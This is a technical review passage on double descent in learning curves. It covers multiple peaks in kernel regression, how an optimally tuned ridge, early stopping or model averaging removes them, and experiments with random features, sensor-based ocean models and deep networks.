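Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai had already connected several descents with the powers of D in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants* (2019). They proved an upper bound on the test error of ridgeless kernel regression that rises and falls as n passes D, D², D³ and so on. But the test error can fall even where its upper bound rises. According to a later paper's classification, their analysis applies to training set sizes between these powers, while the peaks lie at the powers themselves.

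That later paper, *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2023), proves an exact formula for the error in the limit of large D. The formula covers training set sizes proportional to a power of D and sizes between those powers. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the kernel depends only on the dot product. The error can peak near n = D^r/r! for every whole number r. As in the formula Canatar and colleagues had derived with the replica method, target power in later groups enters exactly as label noise does, and the totals of later groups enter as a ridge.

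The main step of the proof concerns the matrix of values of all group-r modes at all training inputs. Its entries are far from independent. For instance, if we know x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ for an input, we know a good deal about x₂x₃. Xiao and colleagues prove that the squared singular values of this matrix nevertheless follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution in the limit, as they would for a matrix of the same shape with independent entries. A group of quadratic or cubic modes therefore behaves like a linear regression with N_r inputs, and it has the same small singular values that make noise so harmful at the threshold.

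The theorem relies on the restrictive assumption that the target's coefficients in group r and all later groups are random, with equal variance within each group, and it gives the error averaged over such targets. Xiao and colleagues left the case of a fixed target open, but their simulations suggest that the averaging isn't needed. The measured error still followed the formula when they used single random draws of a target built from products of neighbouring coordinates, a very special kind of polynomial.

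These simulations had clean labels and no ridge. The kernel contained groups 1 to 7, each with a total s times that of the next, and the target had power 1/K² in group K. There were 24 input dimensions, and s was 32. The training sets ranged from 1 to 24,000 examples, with each size repeated 20 times. The measured test error rose and fell several times, and the formula matched it closely even though D was small.

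At this size, D^r/r! is only a rough guide to where the peaks are. Xiao and colleagues get a better match by counting all modes up to group r, as the conservation law for learnability would suggest. In 24 dimensions, this places the second peak near n = 323 instead of 288, and the fourth near 20,149 instead of 13,824. In a separate test at the second peak, the gap between simulation and formula and the scatter between runs both shrank as they increased D.

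They then varied s, using the kernel of a network with one convolutional layer. The layer cuts the input into six patches of 14 numbers and applies the same function to each. The kernel's groups are six times as large as those of a 14-dimensional sphere, but the theory is otherwise unchanged. The curves had several peaks at s = 32 and s = 128, and fell steadily at s = 2 and s = 8.

Canatar and colleagues' boundary accounts for this in the first stage. The effective noise is the sum of 1/K² for K from 2 to 7, or 0.51, while the level needed for a rise is 3 for s = 2, 0.76 for s = 8, 0.22 for s = 32 and 0.06 for s = 128. In the second stage the effective noise is 1.05, so for s = 8 the large-D theory predicts a slight bump that does not appear in the simulations. In so few dimensions, the first-stage error is still falling at that point and cancels the bump. The general formula, evaluated at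 the actual group sizes, gives a steady fall.

For deep convolutional networks, kernel eigenvalues of the same order of magnitude are no longer exactly equal, and the learning stages can occur at fractional powers of D. Xiao and colleagues outline how their method extends to these kernels, but there is no longer a simple closed formula.

None of these peaks requires n to reach the number of parameters, which is infinite for many of the kernels. Models with a finite number of random features can have another peak, with a different cause, when n reaches the number of parameters.

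### Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others

Stages this distinct depend on the symmetry of the inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian, with variances v_i that are proportional to i⁻ᵃ in the i-th direction and add up to 1, the kernel x·x′ + (x·x′)²/2 has linear modes with eigenvalues v_i and quadratic modes with eigenvalues of roughly v_iv_j. In 100 dimensions, equal variances (a = 0) give linear eigenvalues of 0.01 and quadratic eigenvalues of roughly 0.0001, so the two groups are separate. With a = 0.75, the linear eigenvalues run from about 0.11 down to 0.003, and the largest quadratic one is about 0.012, so the model learns some quadratic modes before it has learned all the linear ones. When the number of dimensions D is large, the two groups begin to overlap once a exceeds one half.

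Two recent papers work out the theory for inputs of this kind. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, show how the decay of the variances carries over to the eigenvalues of polynomial kernels. For one kernel with such a spectrum, they find that the number of examples needed depends on the effective dimension of the data, roughly the number of directions with appreciable variance, and not on D. Learning can therefore take far fewer examples with such inputs than with inputs that vary equally in all directions.

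Rizzi and colleagues also find that, as long as a is below 1, the variance still peaks when n is comparable to D, D² and so on. The drops in the bias, however, no longer coincide with these peaks. The estimate above makes this plausible. With a = 0.75, the linear mode with the largest eigenvalue needs only about ten examples, while the one with the smallest needs several hundred. If most of the target's power lies in the high-variance directions, the model has learned most of the linear part well before n reaches 100. With equal variances, by contrast, the model learns a whole group of modes at once, at the training set sizes where the noise does the most damage.

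## How regularisation removes the peak

Label noise raises the test error most when the training inputs have very small singular values, because a ridgeless model then needs very large weights to fit the label errors. A ridge penalty limits those weights. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the best ridge penalty removes the peak completely, and more data never raises the test error. Results for other inputs are less complete, and in at least one known case more data raises the test error even with the best penalty.

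### What a ridge does to each singular value

Let Λ be the ordinary ridge penalty in a linear regression with d weights. (The equal-eigenvalue model divides it by d, so λ = Λ/d.) To fit a label error of size σ in a direction with singular value s, a ridgeless model needs weights of size σ/s. With a ridge, the size becomes

σs/(s² + Λ).

If s² is far above Λ, this is almost the same as before. But as s goes to zero, it shrinks to zero instead of growing without limit. Its maximum is σ/(2√Λ), at s = √Λ.

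In the earlier regression with 1,000 weights and σ = 0.1, a ridge with Λ = 10 shrinks the fitted noise by only 1 per cent at a singular value of 32. At the smallest singular value for n = 1,000, which is about 0.03, it reduces the fitted noise from about 3 to 0.0003. For the same reason, a ridge makes very large errors near the threshold rarer, as Zhu and Lu explain.

The ridge shrinks the signal by the same factor as the noise. In each direction the model loses a fraction Λ/(s² + Λ) of the true weights. With Λ = 10, this is 1 per cent at s = 32 and nearly everything at s = 0.03. If the labels are clean, there is no label noise to reduce, and Canatar and colleagues find that any ridge then makes the error fall more slowly. At n = 1,000 with clean labels, the ridgeless model recovers the true weights exactly, but with Λ = 10 the test error is 0.05. This error soon becomes small as the training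 set grows, because it shrinks roughly as (λ/α)².

### The best ridge

In the equal-eigenvalue model, with a target of power 1, the test error is (κ² + σ²α)/((κ + α)² − α). The effective regularisation κ increases with λ, so one can look for the best κ first. Setting the derivative with respect to κ to zero and simplifying gives

κ − κ/(κ + α) = σ².

By the equation that defines κ, the left-hand side is just λ. The best ridge is therefore

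λ* = σ².

The best ridge does not depend on the ratio α, so it is the same at every training set size, as Canatar and colleagues also found. At this ridge, the test error simplifies to κ/(κ + α), which is the fraction of each mode that the model has not learned. This fraction always falls as n grows, so the curve has no peak.

For the regression with 1,000 weights and σ² = 0.01, the best λ is 0.01 and the best Λ is 10. The table compares the test error at this penalty with the errors at one tenth and ten times the penalty.

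| Training examples | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 | Λ = 10 (best) | Λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The best ridge penalty lowers test error a lot near the threshold and hardly at all at 500 or 2,000 examples. Near the threshold, penalties ten times too small and ten times too large give about the same test error, and both are far better than no penalty. With 1,100 examples or more, the larger penalty is worse than none.

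These values hold for large d. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, derived the best ridge for any n and d. Gaussian inputs with equal variances look the same in every direction, so each singular direction contains, on average, an equal share ‖β‖²/d of the true weights' squared length. The test error is then the average, over training inputs, of a sum with one term for each of the d directions:

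(Λ²‖β‖²/d + σ²s²)/(s² + Λ)².

The first part is the lost signal and the second the fitted noise. If n is less than d, the directions that the data do not cover have s = 0. The derivative of each term with respect to Λ has the sign of Λ‖β‖²/d − σ², whatever the value of s. All directions therefore agree on the best penalty,

Λ* = dσ²/‖β‖².

With ‖β‖ = 1, dividing by d gives λ* = σ² again.

Some software minimises the average squared misfit per example instead of the sum, as do Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. The best penalty is then Λ*/n, which falls as the training set grows, but the resulting model is the same.

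Parts of the target that the model can't express also count as noise here. In the earlier example with clean labels, the model uses 800 of 960 inputs. The omitted inputs have a fifth of the power of the included ones, so the best λ is 0.2, or Λ = 160. At n = 720, this ridge penalty cuts the test error from 1.75 to 0.50, as much as adding 100 of the 160 omitted inputs would.

### Why more data cannot hurt at the best ridge

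Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for a linear target, Gaussian inputs with equal variances and Gaussian label noise, the expected test error at the best ridge penalty never increases when a training example is added. The theorem holds for every true weight vector, noise level, training set size and input dimension.

At Λ = Λ*, the term for each direction simplifies to σ²/(s² + Λ*), which decreases as the singular value s grows. Adding a training example never lowers a singular value. To see this, we list all d singular values in decreasing order, with zeros for the directions the data don't cover. The new example adds a row to the data matrix, and by Cauchy's interlacing theorem each new singular value is at least as large as the old value at the same place in the list. No term of the error therefore rises, and averaging over the random inputs completes the proof.

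In the earlier discussion of the threshold, the smallest singular value fell only because the zeros were left out. A new example raises one singular value from zero to a small positive number s. Without a ridge, the error in that direction jumps from ‖β‖²/d to σ²/s², which is very large when s is small. At the best ridge, the error is also ‖β‖²/d when s is zero, but it falls smoothly as s increases.

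The theorem applies to each fixed target separately, which makes it stronger than a result averaged over random targets. The averaged result would be unsurprising. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) notes that if the true weights are independent Gaussian variables with equal variances, and the noise is also Gaussian, suitably tuned ridge regression gives the best possible predictions on average. Extra data can't make the best possible predictor worse, as in Sollich's case of a student with the right assumptions.

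### How far below the best value the ridge can go

A second theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues says that any fixed ridge larger than Λ* is also safe. The test error is higher than it needs to be, but it still never rises with n. Their proof in fact needs only half of Λ*. For a fixed Λ, the error term for a direction decreases with s² everywhere as long as

Λ ≥ dσ²/(2‖β‖²),

and the interlacing argument does the rest.

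For large d, the phase boundary from the previous section shows how much of this margin is necessary. When σ² is at least 3, the curve has no peak if λ ≥ (σ² − 1)/2. This threshold approaches half the best ridge as the noise increases. For very weak noise, the boundary formula f(λ) reduces to 9λ, so a ninth of the best ridge is enough. At σ² = 0.57, the smallest ridge that removes the peak is 0.1, or 18 per cent of the best ridge.

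In the example with 1,000 weights, the penalty Λ = 1 is just below the boundary of 1.2, and its curve has a barely visible bump, rising from 0.169 at n = 940 to about 0.173 at n = 980. Avoiding a peak therefore takes much less regularisation than minimising the error.

However, Patil and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive ridge, no matter how large, more data raises the error at some noise levels.

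For kernels that learn in stages, the ridge also has to change as the training set grows. Canatar and colleagues find that in each stage the best effective ridge equals that stage's effective noise, but the same explicit ridge gives a different effective ridge in each stage. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, clean labels and two peaks, the best explicit ridge, in units of the first group's total eigenvalue, is 0.24 in the first stage and 0.003 in the second. If the ridge stays at 0.24, the model needs about 120,000 examples to learn half of the second group, instead of about 4,200. If it is 0.003 from the start, the first peak remains.

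### A case where the best ridge fails

Nakkiran and colleagues also found a case where test error rises with n even with the best ridge penalty for each n. With probability 0.98 the input is (1, 0) and the label is exactly 1. With probability 0.02 the input is (0, 1) and the label is 20 or −20 with equal probability. The true weights are (1, 0), so a linear model can express the target, but all the label noise is in the rare (0, 1) examples.

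With one training example, the best ridge is 0.167 and the error is 0.157. With two, the best ridge is 0.643 and the error is 0.179. (The paper's figures, 8.157 and 8.179, are higher by 8 because they include the noise on the test labels.)

Adding a second training example roughly doubles the chance that the training set contains a noisy label. The noisy weight then needs a strong ridge and the clean weight a weak one, but both must use the same ridge. In the theorem's setting, the same ridge is best for every direction, which isn't true here. The case is artificial and the rise is between one and two examples, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. But it proves that tuning the ridge can't guarantee a falling test error curve for all data.

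### Inputs with unequal variances

For Gaussian inputs whose variance differs between directions, and label noise of the same variance for every input, Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that test error still never rises with the number of training examples n if the best ridge penalty is used for each n. They reduced the conjecture to two matrix inequalities and checked these numerically in a variety of cases.

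They also simulated a regression with 30 inputs, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1. Nearly all of the true weight vector was in a low-variance direction, and σ was 0.5. Averaged over 5,000 trials, the ridgeless error peaked near n = 15, the number of high-variance directions, and again at n = 30. With the best ridge for each n, the error fell steadily, but that ridge changed with n, unlike in the equal-variance case.

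A different penalty avoids the problem. Rescaling the inputs to equal variances turns the regression into the one covered by the theorem. In the original coordinates, this amounts to penalising the mean square of the model's output instead of the sum of its squared weights. (The paper's formula for this penalty uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, but its change of variables gives the covariance matrix itself.) This requires knowing the covariances, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

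Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved the conjecture's claim in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Their proof uses an average of ridgeless models, each fitted to a random subset of k training examples. In the limit, the average over all such subsets has the same test error as ridge regression on the full training set, with a ridge that depends on k. If k stays fixed while n grows, there are more subsets to average over, and the error falls. The error at the best k therefore can't rise with more data, and neither can the error at the best ridge, because the two are equal.

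The result holds for a wide range of covariances and any relation between inputs and labels, as long as their distributions have finite moments of order slightly above four. The inputs must be linear combinations of independent variables, and the signal and noise strengths must not change with n. The two-input counterexample is outside this limit.

Patil and colleagues later extended the result to test inputs or targets that differ from those in training. They also trained on 25 to 200 MNIST images and removed some digits from the test set. With the best ridge penalty, the error fell steadily as the number of training images grew, for every version of the test set.

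The conjecture still appears to be open for finite n and unequal variances. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) describes exact analysis of the prediction error at finite sample sizes as challenging, even for a simple Gaussian model with equally noisy labels. Given the limit theorem, any violation at moderate or large n would have to be small.

A ridge can remove the peak without being the best form of regularisation. It shrinks each singular direction by the factor s²/(s² + Λ), but other functions of s are possible. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* compares all continuous choices in the limit of large n and d. No ridge value achieves the lowest possible error unless the true weights' squared length is distributed over the input variances in the same proportions as the directions themselves.

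### Random features and convolutional networks

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested tuning outside linear regression. They passed images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, through 500 random features and trained only the weights on those features. Each feature is a random weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with negative sums set to zero. With too little regularisation, the share of misclassified test images rose and fell again as the training set grew. With the best ridge penalty, it fell steadily, and the best penalty seemed to be the same for every training set size.

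They also trained five-layer convolutional networks on the CIFAR-100 photographs, without added label noise, for a million gradient steps each. They regularised the networks with weight decay, which is a ridge penalty on the weights. The error had a peak when there was little or no weight decay, but the best amount largely removed it. This experiment varied the width of the network, not the number of training examples, so it is only indirect evidence about learning curves. The best weight decay also changed with the width, so a value tuned for one network may leave a peak in another.

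### Regularisation without an explicit ridge

A kernel with a slowly decaying spectrum regularises itself, because the modes not yet learned add to the effective ridge. For the Gaussian kernel in high dimensions, the effective ridge in the first stage depends only on the width ω and is larger for narrower kernels, so one can tune it by changing ω. If the effective noise is 0.25, a width of ω² ≈ 2.3 gives the best effective ridge without any explicit penalty. Canatar and colleagues varied ω in simulations and found that the first-stage error was lowest, and had no peak, when the effective ridge equalled the effective noise.

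They also calculated the spectra of kernels that describe very wide neural networks with the rectifier activation, which sets negative values to zero. The eigenvalues of the first groups decay more slowly in deeper networks. This gives deeper networks a larger effective ridge in the early stages, so peaks are less likely there.

The built-in ridge can also be too large. If the later groups alone exceed the effective noise, the best explicit ridge is negative, though most software tries only positive values. Patil and colleagues describe the same effect in linear regression with more weights than examples, when the true weights lie mainly in high-variance directions and the noise is weak. A negative ridge then removes some of the excess shrinkage but increases variance.

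**Early stopping** works much like a ridge. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights and takes very small steps to reduce half the summed squared misfit. After training time t (the number of steps times the step size), the model has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−ts²) of the labels' component in a direction with singular value s. It fits directions with large singular values first and those with small ones, which amplify noise, last. A ridge of Λ = 1/t fits a similar fraction, ts²/(1 + ts²).

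The interlacing argument works here too. For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the error in each direction is

exp(−2ts²)‖β‖²/d + σ²(1 − exp(−ts²))²/s²,

and it decreases with s² everywhere if t is at most 2/Λ*. Any fixed training time up to that limit therefore gives a test error that never rises with n. This matches the condition that a ridge must be at least half of Λ*. In the example with 1,000 weights, the limit is t = 0.2. Training to convergence removes the protection and brings back the ridgeless peak.

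**Averaging several models** is the method behind the proof by Patil and Du. A model fitted to a subset of the examples has a large variance, partly because of which examples the subset happens to contain. Averaging over many subsets removes that part. With equal input variances and k less than both n and d, their equations give the matching ridge as

Λ = (d − k)(n − k)/k.

At n = d = 1,000, averaging the ridgeless models trained on all subsets of 905 examples corresponds to using Λ = 10, the best ridge in the example. A single one of these models has an error of 0.19, and the averaged model has an error of 0.10. Smaller subsets correspond to a stronger ridge. Averaging models trained on the full training set would change nothing, because the ridgeless solution is the same every time.

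Patil and Du tested the correspondence on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a third image collection, using 100 subsets, whereas the theory assumes all possible subsets. Pairs of subset size and ridge penalty that should be equivalent gave similar results. Simulations with random features and several kernels showed the same pattern, but the correspondence is a conjecture for these models. Patil and Du also note that earlier work has linked ridge regression to other methods, including dropout, noisy training and data augmentation.

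### Choosing the strength when the noise is unknown

The formula for Λ* requires the noise variance and the length of the true weight vector, which are usually unknown in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest trying several strengths and keeping the one with the lowest error on a validation set of labelled examples held back from training. Cross-validation does the same with several splits of the data. Generalised cross-validation needs no held-back examples, and Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that it estimates the test error accurately for a broad class of kernels.

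The search can be coarse, because the error changes slowly around the best ridge. In the table above, a factor of ten in either direction never does more than about double the error. A wide grid with a few values per factor of ten is enough to avoid the peak in such a case. The theorems assume the best ridge for the distribution, however, and a validation set gives only an estimate of it. With few validation examples, an unlucky choice can still make the error go up when data are added. (Learning rules built to be monotone try to exclude this.)

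Whatever the method, tuning has to be repeated when the training set grows, except in the equal-variance case. A ridge that suits a small training set may be far too strong for the next learning stage, as in the 100-dimensional example. In software that averages the misfit over examples, keeping the old value also makes the penalty grow in proportion to n.

In Gaussian process regression, one can also tune the regularisation to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density the model assigns to the training labels before fitting them. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) studied this approach in *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes*. They held the number of examples fixed, increased the number of inputs, and assumed labels of pure noise. The marginal likelihood then improved with every added input. But a loss that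 adds the model's predicted variance to its squared error still had a peak, on both artificial and real data. They attribute the shape of this loss to how the tuned regularisation changes with the number of inputs and affects the predicted variance.

A tuning criterion can therefore improve steadily while a measure of predictive quality does not. Tuning directly on squared prediction error is safer if the aim is a low test error. Hodgkinson's result is about added inputs, though, and doesn't show that learning curves peak under the same tuning.

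### Sea temperatures from a few sensors

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) found the same problem in scientific computing, in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*. A reduced-order model describes a large system, such as the temperature of the ocean surface, using a small number of patterns. Researchers estimate the strength of each pattern from a few sensor readings, then use those estimates to reconstruct the rest of the system.

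Their data were 1,727 weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 grid points. They used 1,381 maps to find the 100 strongest patterns and the other 346 for testing. The horizontal axis of their error curves is the number of sensors, not the number of maps, but each sensor reading acts mathematically as a training example because it gives one equation for the 100 unknown pattern strengths. The threshold is therefore at 100 sensors. Measurement errors act as label noise, and the weaker patterns left out of the model act as an unexpressible component.

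They tried all 16 combinations of four choices: random or optimised sensor positions, maps with or without the weaker patterns, noisy or exact readings, and least squares with or without regularisation. Regularisation removed the spike in every combination. Without regularisation, least squares produced a spike whenever the readings were noisy or the maps included the weaker patterns. With exact readings and no weaker patterns, it reconstructed the maps perfectly from 100 sensors.

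With noisy readings from random sensors and no regularisation, the root-mean-square error exceeded 100 times the standard deviation of the data at 100 sensors. It had already jumped to about 10 times the standard deviation at the 24th sensor, far from the threshold, because that sensor was at a place where the 100 patterns hardly vary and so created a very small eigenvalue. Optimising the sensor positions delayed the large errors until about 100 sensors but did not prevent them. With regularisation and the same random sensors, the error was below half a standard deviation after the first few sensors and fell slowly after that.

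The regulariser was a ridge with a separate strength for each pattern, equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of that pattern's amplitude. This applies the rule for Λ* to each pattern, since dσ²/‖β‖² is also the noise variance divided by the mean square of a weight. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar then multiplied all the ridge strengths by a common factor. A factor of 1 gave the lowest error at every number of sensors. Smaller factors brought back a peak near 100 sensors, which became steeper as the factor shrank. With larger factors, the error fell steadily as sensors were added but was higher than with a factor of 1.

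A second test used sensors to speed up a simulation of the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, a wave equation. A common design in this field takes exactly as many sensor points as patterns. Without regularisation, this is the worst choice, and some simulations with close to that number of sensor points diverged. With regularisation, the simulations needed fewer sensor points to reach their lowest error.

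## Random features and neural networks

A neural network learns its own features during training, which the formulas for linear and kernel regression don't allow for. The random feature model is a step towards real networks. It has two layers of weights, but the first keeps the random values it started with, and training changes only the second. With D inputs and N hidden units, the prediction is

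a₁ψ(w₁·x/√D) + a₂ψ(w₂·x/√D) + … + a_Nψ(w_N·x/√D).

The vectors wᵢ are random and fixed, the weights aᵢ are learned, and ψ is a non-linear function such as tanh. Training is therefore linear regression on N features, with the interpolation threshold at n = N. Unlike in plain linear regression, the number of weights can differ from the number of inputs.

Ordinary network training sometimes comes close to this model. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) replace a network's output by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. The change in output is then the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The approximation is good if the weights hardly change during training, which researchers call lazy training. The slopes depend on the input and the random initial weights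 but not on the training data, so they act as fixed random features. A two-layer network has N of these features for its second layer and ND for its first. Gradient descent with equal step sizes finds the exact fit closest to the initial weights, which is the minimum-norm solution for the weight changes.

### What a random first layer leaves out

The test error of a random feature model can peak at n = N even if the labels are clean and the target is linear. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) trace this peak to the non-linearity of ψ, which the model can't compensate for. They call this non-linearity deterministic noise. In this report's terms, it creates an unexpressible component.

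With many Gaussian inputs, each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus an independent noise term. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, define the degree of linearity r as the linear part's share of the feature's mean square. It is 1 for a linear function, about 0.92 for tanh, 0.5 for the rectifier and 0 for the absolute value. A finite number of tanh features can't reproduce a linear target exactly, because their non-linear parts never cancel completely.

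Under this equivalence, tanh features miss about a quarter of the target's power when N = D and about 1 per cent when N = 10D. The earlier formula for omitted inputs then gives the ridgeless test error above the threshold. With N = 10D, clean labels and a target of power 1, this error is about 0.02 at n = 2N, 0.1 at n = 1.1N and 0.9 at n = 1.01N, so the missing 1 per cent makes the model almost useless just past the threshold.

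When the first layer is fixed, the missing part counts as bias. But a different random first layer would miss a different part. If we average over first layers as well as training sets, nearly all of the missing 1 per cent counts as variance, and the bias is only 0.01², or 0.0001.

### Splitting the variance

The predictions now depend on three random draws: the training inputs, the label errors and the first layer. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli and colleagues deal with them one at a time. They define the noise variance as the scatter in the predictions when only the label errors change. They then average the predictions over label errors and redraw the first layer, which gives the initialisation variance. Finally, they average over first layers as well and redraw the training inputs, which gives the sampling variance. The remaining error is the bias.

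They calculated these parts for n = D, label noise as strong as the target and a tiny ridge, while varying the number of features, N. As N passes n, the noise variance and initialisation variance both peak sharply. The sampling variance and bias stay finite and are constant once N exceeds n. They concluded that noise and initialisation cause the peak in test error.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object that such a conclusion depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the choice of data is one coin toss, the choice of first layer is another, and the prediction is 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. Someone who holds the data fixed and redraws the first layer will attribute all the variance to the first layer, while someone who does the opposite will attribute it all to the data. But neither coin alone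 affects the average prediction, so the variance comes entirely from the combination.

Adlam and Pennington therefore give each combination of random draws its own term, containing only the variance that the draws explain together and not separately. They prove that this is the only split that treats all draws alike and adds up consistently. For ridgeless random features and a linear target, five terms are non-zero:

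| Source of variance | At n = N | After averaging over k first layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | finite | unchanged |
| First layer | finite | divided by k |
| Training inputs with label noise | finite | unchanged |
| First layer with training inputs | infinite | divided by k |
| First layer with training inputs and label noise | infinite | divided by k |

Label noise raises the peak but isn't necessary for it. The two papers' decompositions are mathematically consistent, since the initialisation variance in *Double Trouble in Double Descent* is the first-layer term plus its interaction with the inputs. The symmetric split shows the cause more clearly. Near the threshold, the inputs and the first layer together determine which training examples almost cancel out. Redrawing either one changes the direction of the resulting large errors, so they average out.

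Averaging the predictions of random features models with different first layers reduces the peak in test error, because these models differ even when trained on the same data, and they differ most at the peak. Plain ridgeless regression doesn't have this option, since the same data always produce the same model. Averaging models trained on independent training sets also works, but those sets could instead be combined into one.

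Both papers mostly vary the number of features, N, at a fixed n. But the terms become infinite when n = N, which can also be reached by adding examples. d'Ascoli and colleagues also plotted test error against n for one model, one model with twice as many features, and the average of two models of the original size. Doubling the features moves the peak to a training set twice as large. Around the new peak, averaging two small models gives lower test error than training one large model.

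### Two peaks on one learning curve

In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli and colleagues varied both n and N and found that a single learning curve can have two peaks, one where n equals the input dimension D and another where n equals the number of features N. With tanh features, only the peak at n = N was visible when the label noise had half the target's power, but both peaks were visible when the noise was five times as strong as the target.

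The feature matrix is the sum of a linear part, whose rank can't exceed D, and a non-linear part, whose rank can reach N. When N is much larger than D and n exceeds D, the features' covariance matrix has D large eigenvalues from the linear part and N − D small ones from the non-linear part. Its smallest non-zero eigenvalue approaches zero only at n = N. At n = D the linear part alone would have eigenvalues near zero, but the non-linear part raises them, much as a ridge penalty would.

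The peak at n = D is thus the first-stage peak of the kernel theory, and that theory explains why it needs so much noise. For wide tanh networks, the non-linear part adds an effective ridge of about 0.09 (0.08/0.92). By the phase boundary, the error can then rise only if the noise has at least half the target's power, and the explicit ridge in these calculations raises that threshold further. With noise five times as strong as the target, the error should rise from the first example. This agrees with d'Ascoli and colleagues' remark that in most cases the error doesn't fall before the first peak, so "triple descent" is often a misnomer.

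| | Peak at n = D | Peak at n = N |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | label noise in the linear part | label noise and the random first layer |
| With clean labels | disappears | remains |
| Averaging over first layers | little effect | much lower |
| Small ridge | little effect | much lower |
| More non-linear features | lower | higher |
| During training | appears early | appears late |

For the first three rows, they split the variance along the n axis, using rectifier features with N = 100D. Averaging over ten first layers left the peak at n = D almost unchanged. This makes sense because all ten models share the same label errors, and the same peak exists in the kernel limit, where the first layer adds no variance.

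Their conclusion that a ridge can't suppress this peak is too strong. They raised the ridge from 0.00001 to about 0.001, which is tiny compared with the effective ridge already present. According to the kernel theory, a ridge that brings the total up to the level of the effective noise would remove the peak.

The peak at n = N appears late in training because only that peak involves singular values close to zero, and gradient descent fits directions with small singular values last. Stopping early therefore prevents that peak but may leave the other.

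d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same two peaks in fully trained networks with three layers of weights and 196 Gaussian inputs. The labels came from another network with random weights, plus strong noise. Real images changed the picture. In the random feature model, small MNIST images still gave peaks at D and N. In trained networks, images gave a broad region of high error below n = D, and the later peak moved to training set sizes that grew more slowly than the number of weights. Unequal input variances explain the first change, as they do in linear regression. The second is harder to explain with fixed features, and d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute it to data that are easier to fit than noise.

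### Translation models and image classifiers

The best-known experiments on deep networks are in *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019). In one of them, Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers of different widths to translate German sentences from TED talks into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 sentence pairs and training for 80,000 steps. The larger training set lowered the test loss at most widths. But it also moved the peak in test loss towards wider models, so at some intermediate widths 4.5 times as much data raised the loss. They then fixed two widths and varied the number of sentence pairs. At both widths, test loss rose with more data over some range of training set sizes.

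The labels in these translations vary in ways the model can't predict, even though nobody added label noise. A sentence has many good translations, and the training data contain only one of them. The loss was perplexity rather than squared error, and it is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct next word.

Nakkiran and colleagues added label noise to image datasets by giving a fixed share of the training images a random wrong class. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error had a plateau near the threshold as they widened the network, and label noise turned the plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, test error peaked even with clean labels. The image results were weaker when they varied the training set size. For five-layer convolutional networks of intermediate width, training on four times as many images did not lower test error, but the result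 was mostly a plateau rather than a clear rise.

They suspected that label noise matters only because it makes the target harder for the network to represent. If a fixed rule changed some labels but was so complicated that it looked random to the network, a perfect predictor could still get every label right. They expected the same peak in this case as with truly random errors. This extends the idea of an unexpressible component from kernels to deep networks, which is plausible but rests on analogy rather than calculation.

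All these models were trained nearly to completion, and most had no explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Nakkiran and colleagues reported no setting in which more data hurt when training was stopped at the best moment, but they knew of no reason it couldn't happen.

### Effective model complexity

To unify the three kinds of double descent, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of training examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error of at most ε. This number depends on the network's size, the data and the length of training. It rises with longer training and falls with noisier labels.

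They hypothesize that if this number is far below or far above n, any change that increases it will lower the test error. If it is close to n, such a change may lower or raise the error. Adding data moves n towards this number and then past it, so a model can get worse while the two are close.

Effective complexity works well as a rule of thumb for finding where test error may peak. It accounts for how label noise, longer training and data augmentation shift the peak in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, which the number of parameters alone can't do. But it is a weak explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to choose ε and used 0.1. They also couldn't specify how close to n the effective complexity must be to fall in the critical range, and within that range the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall. Finding the effective complexity requires training the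 model on sets of many sizes, and knowing it still isn't enough to predict how high the peak will be, or whether there will be one at all.

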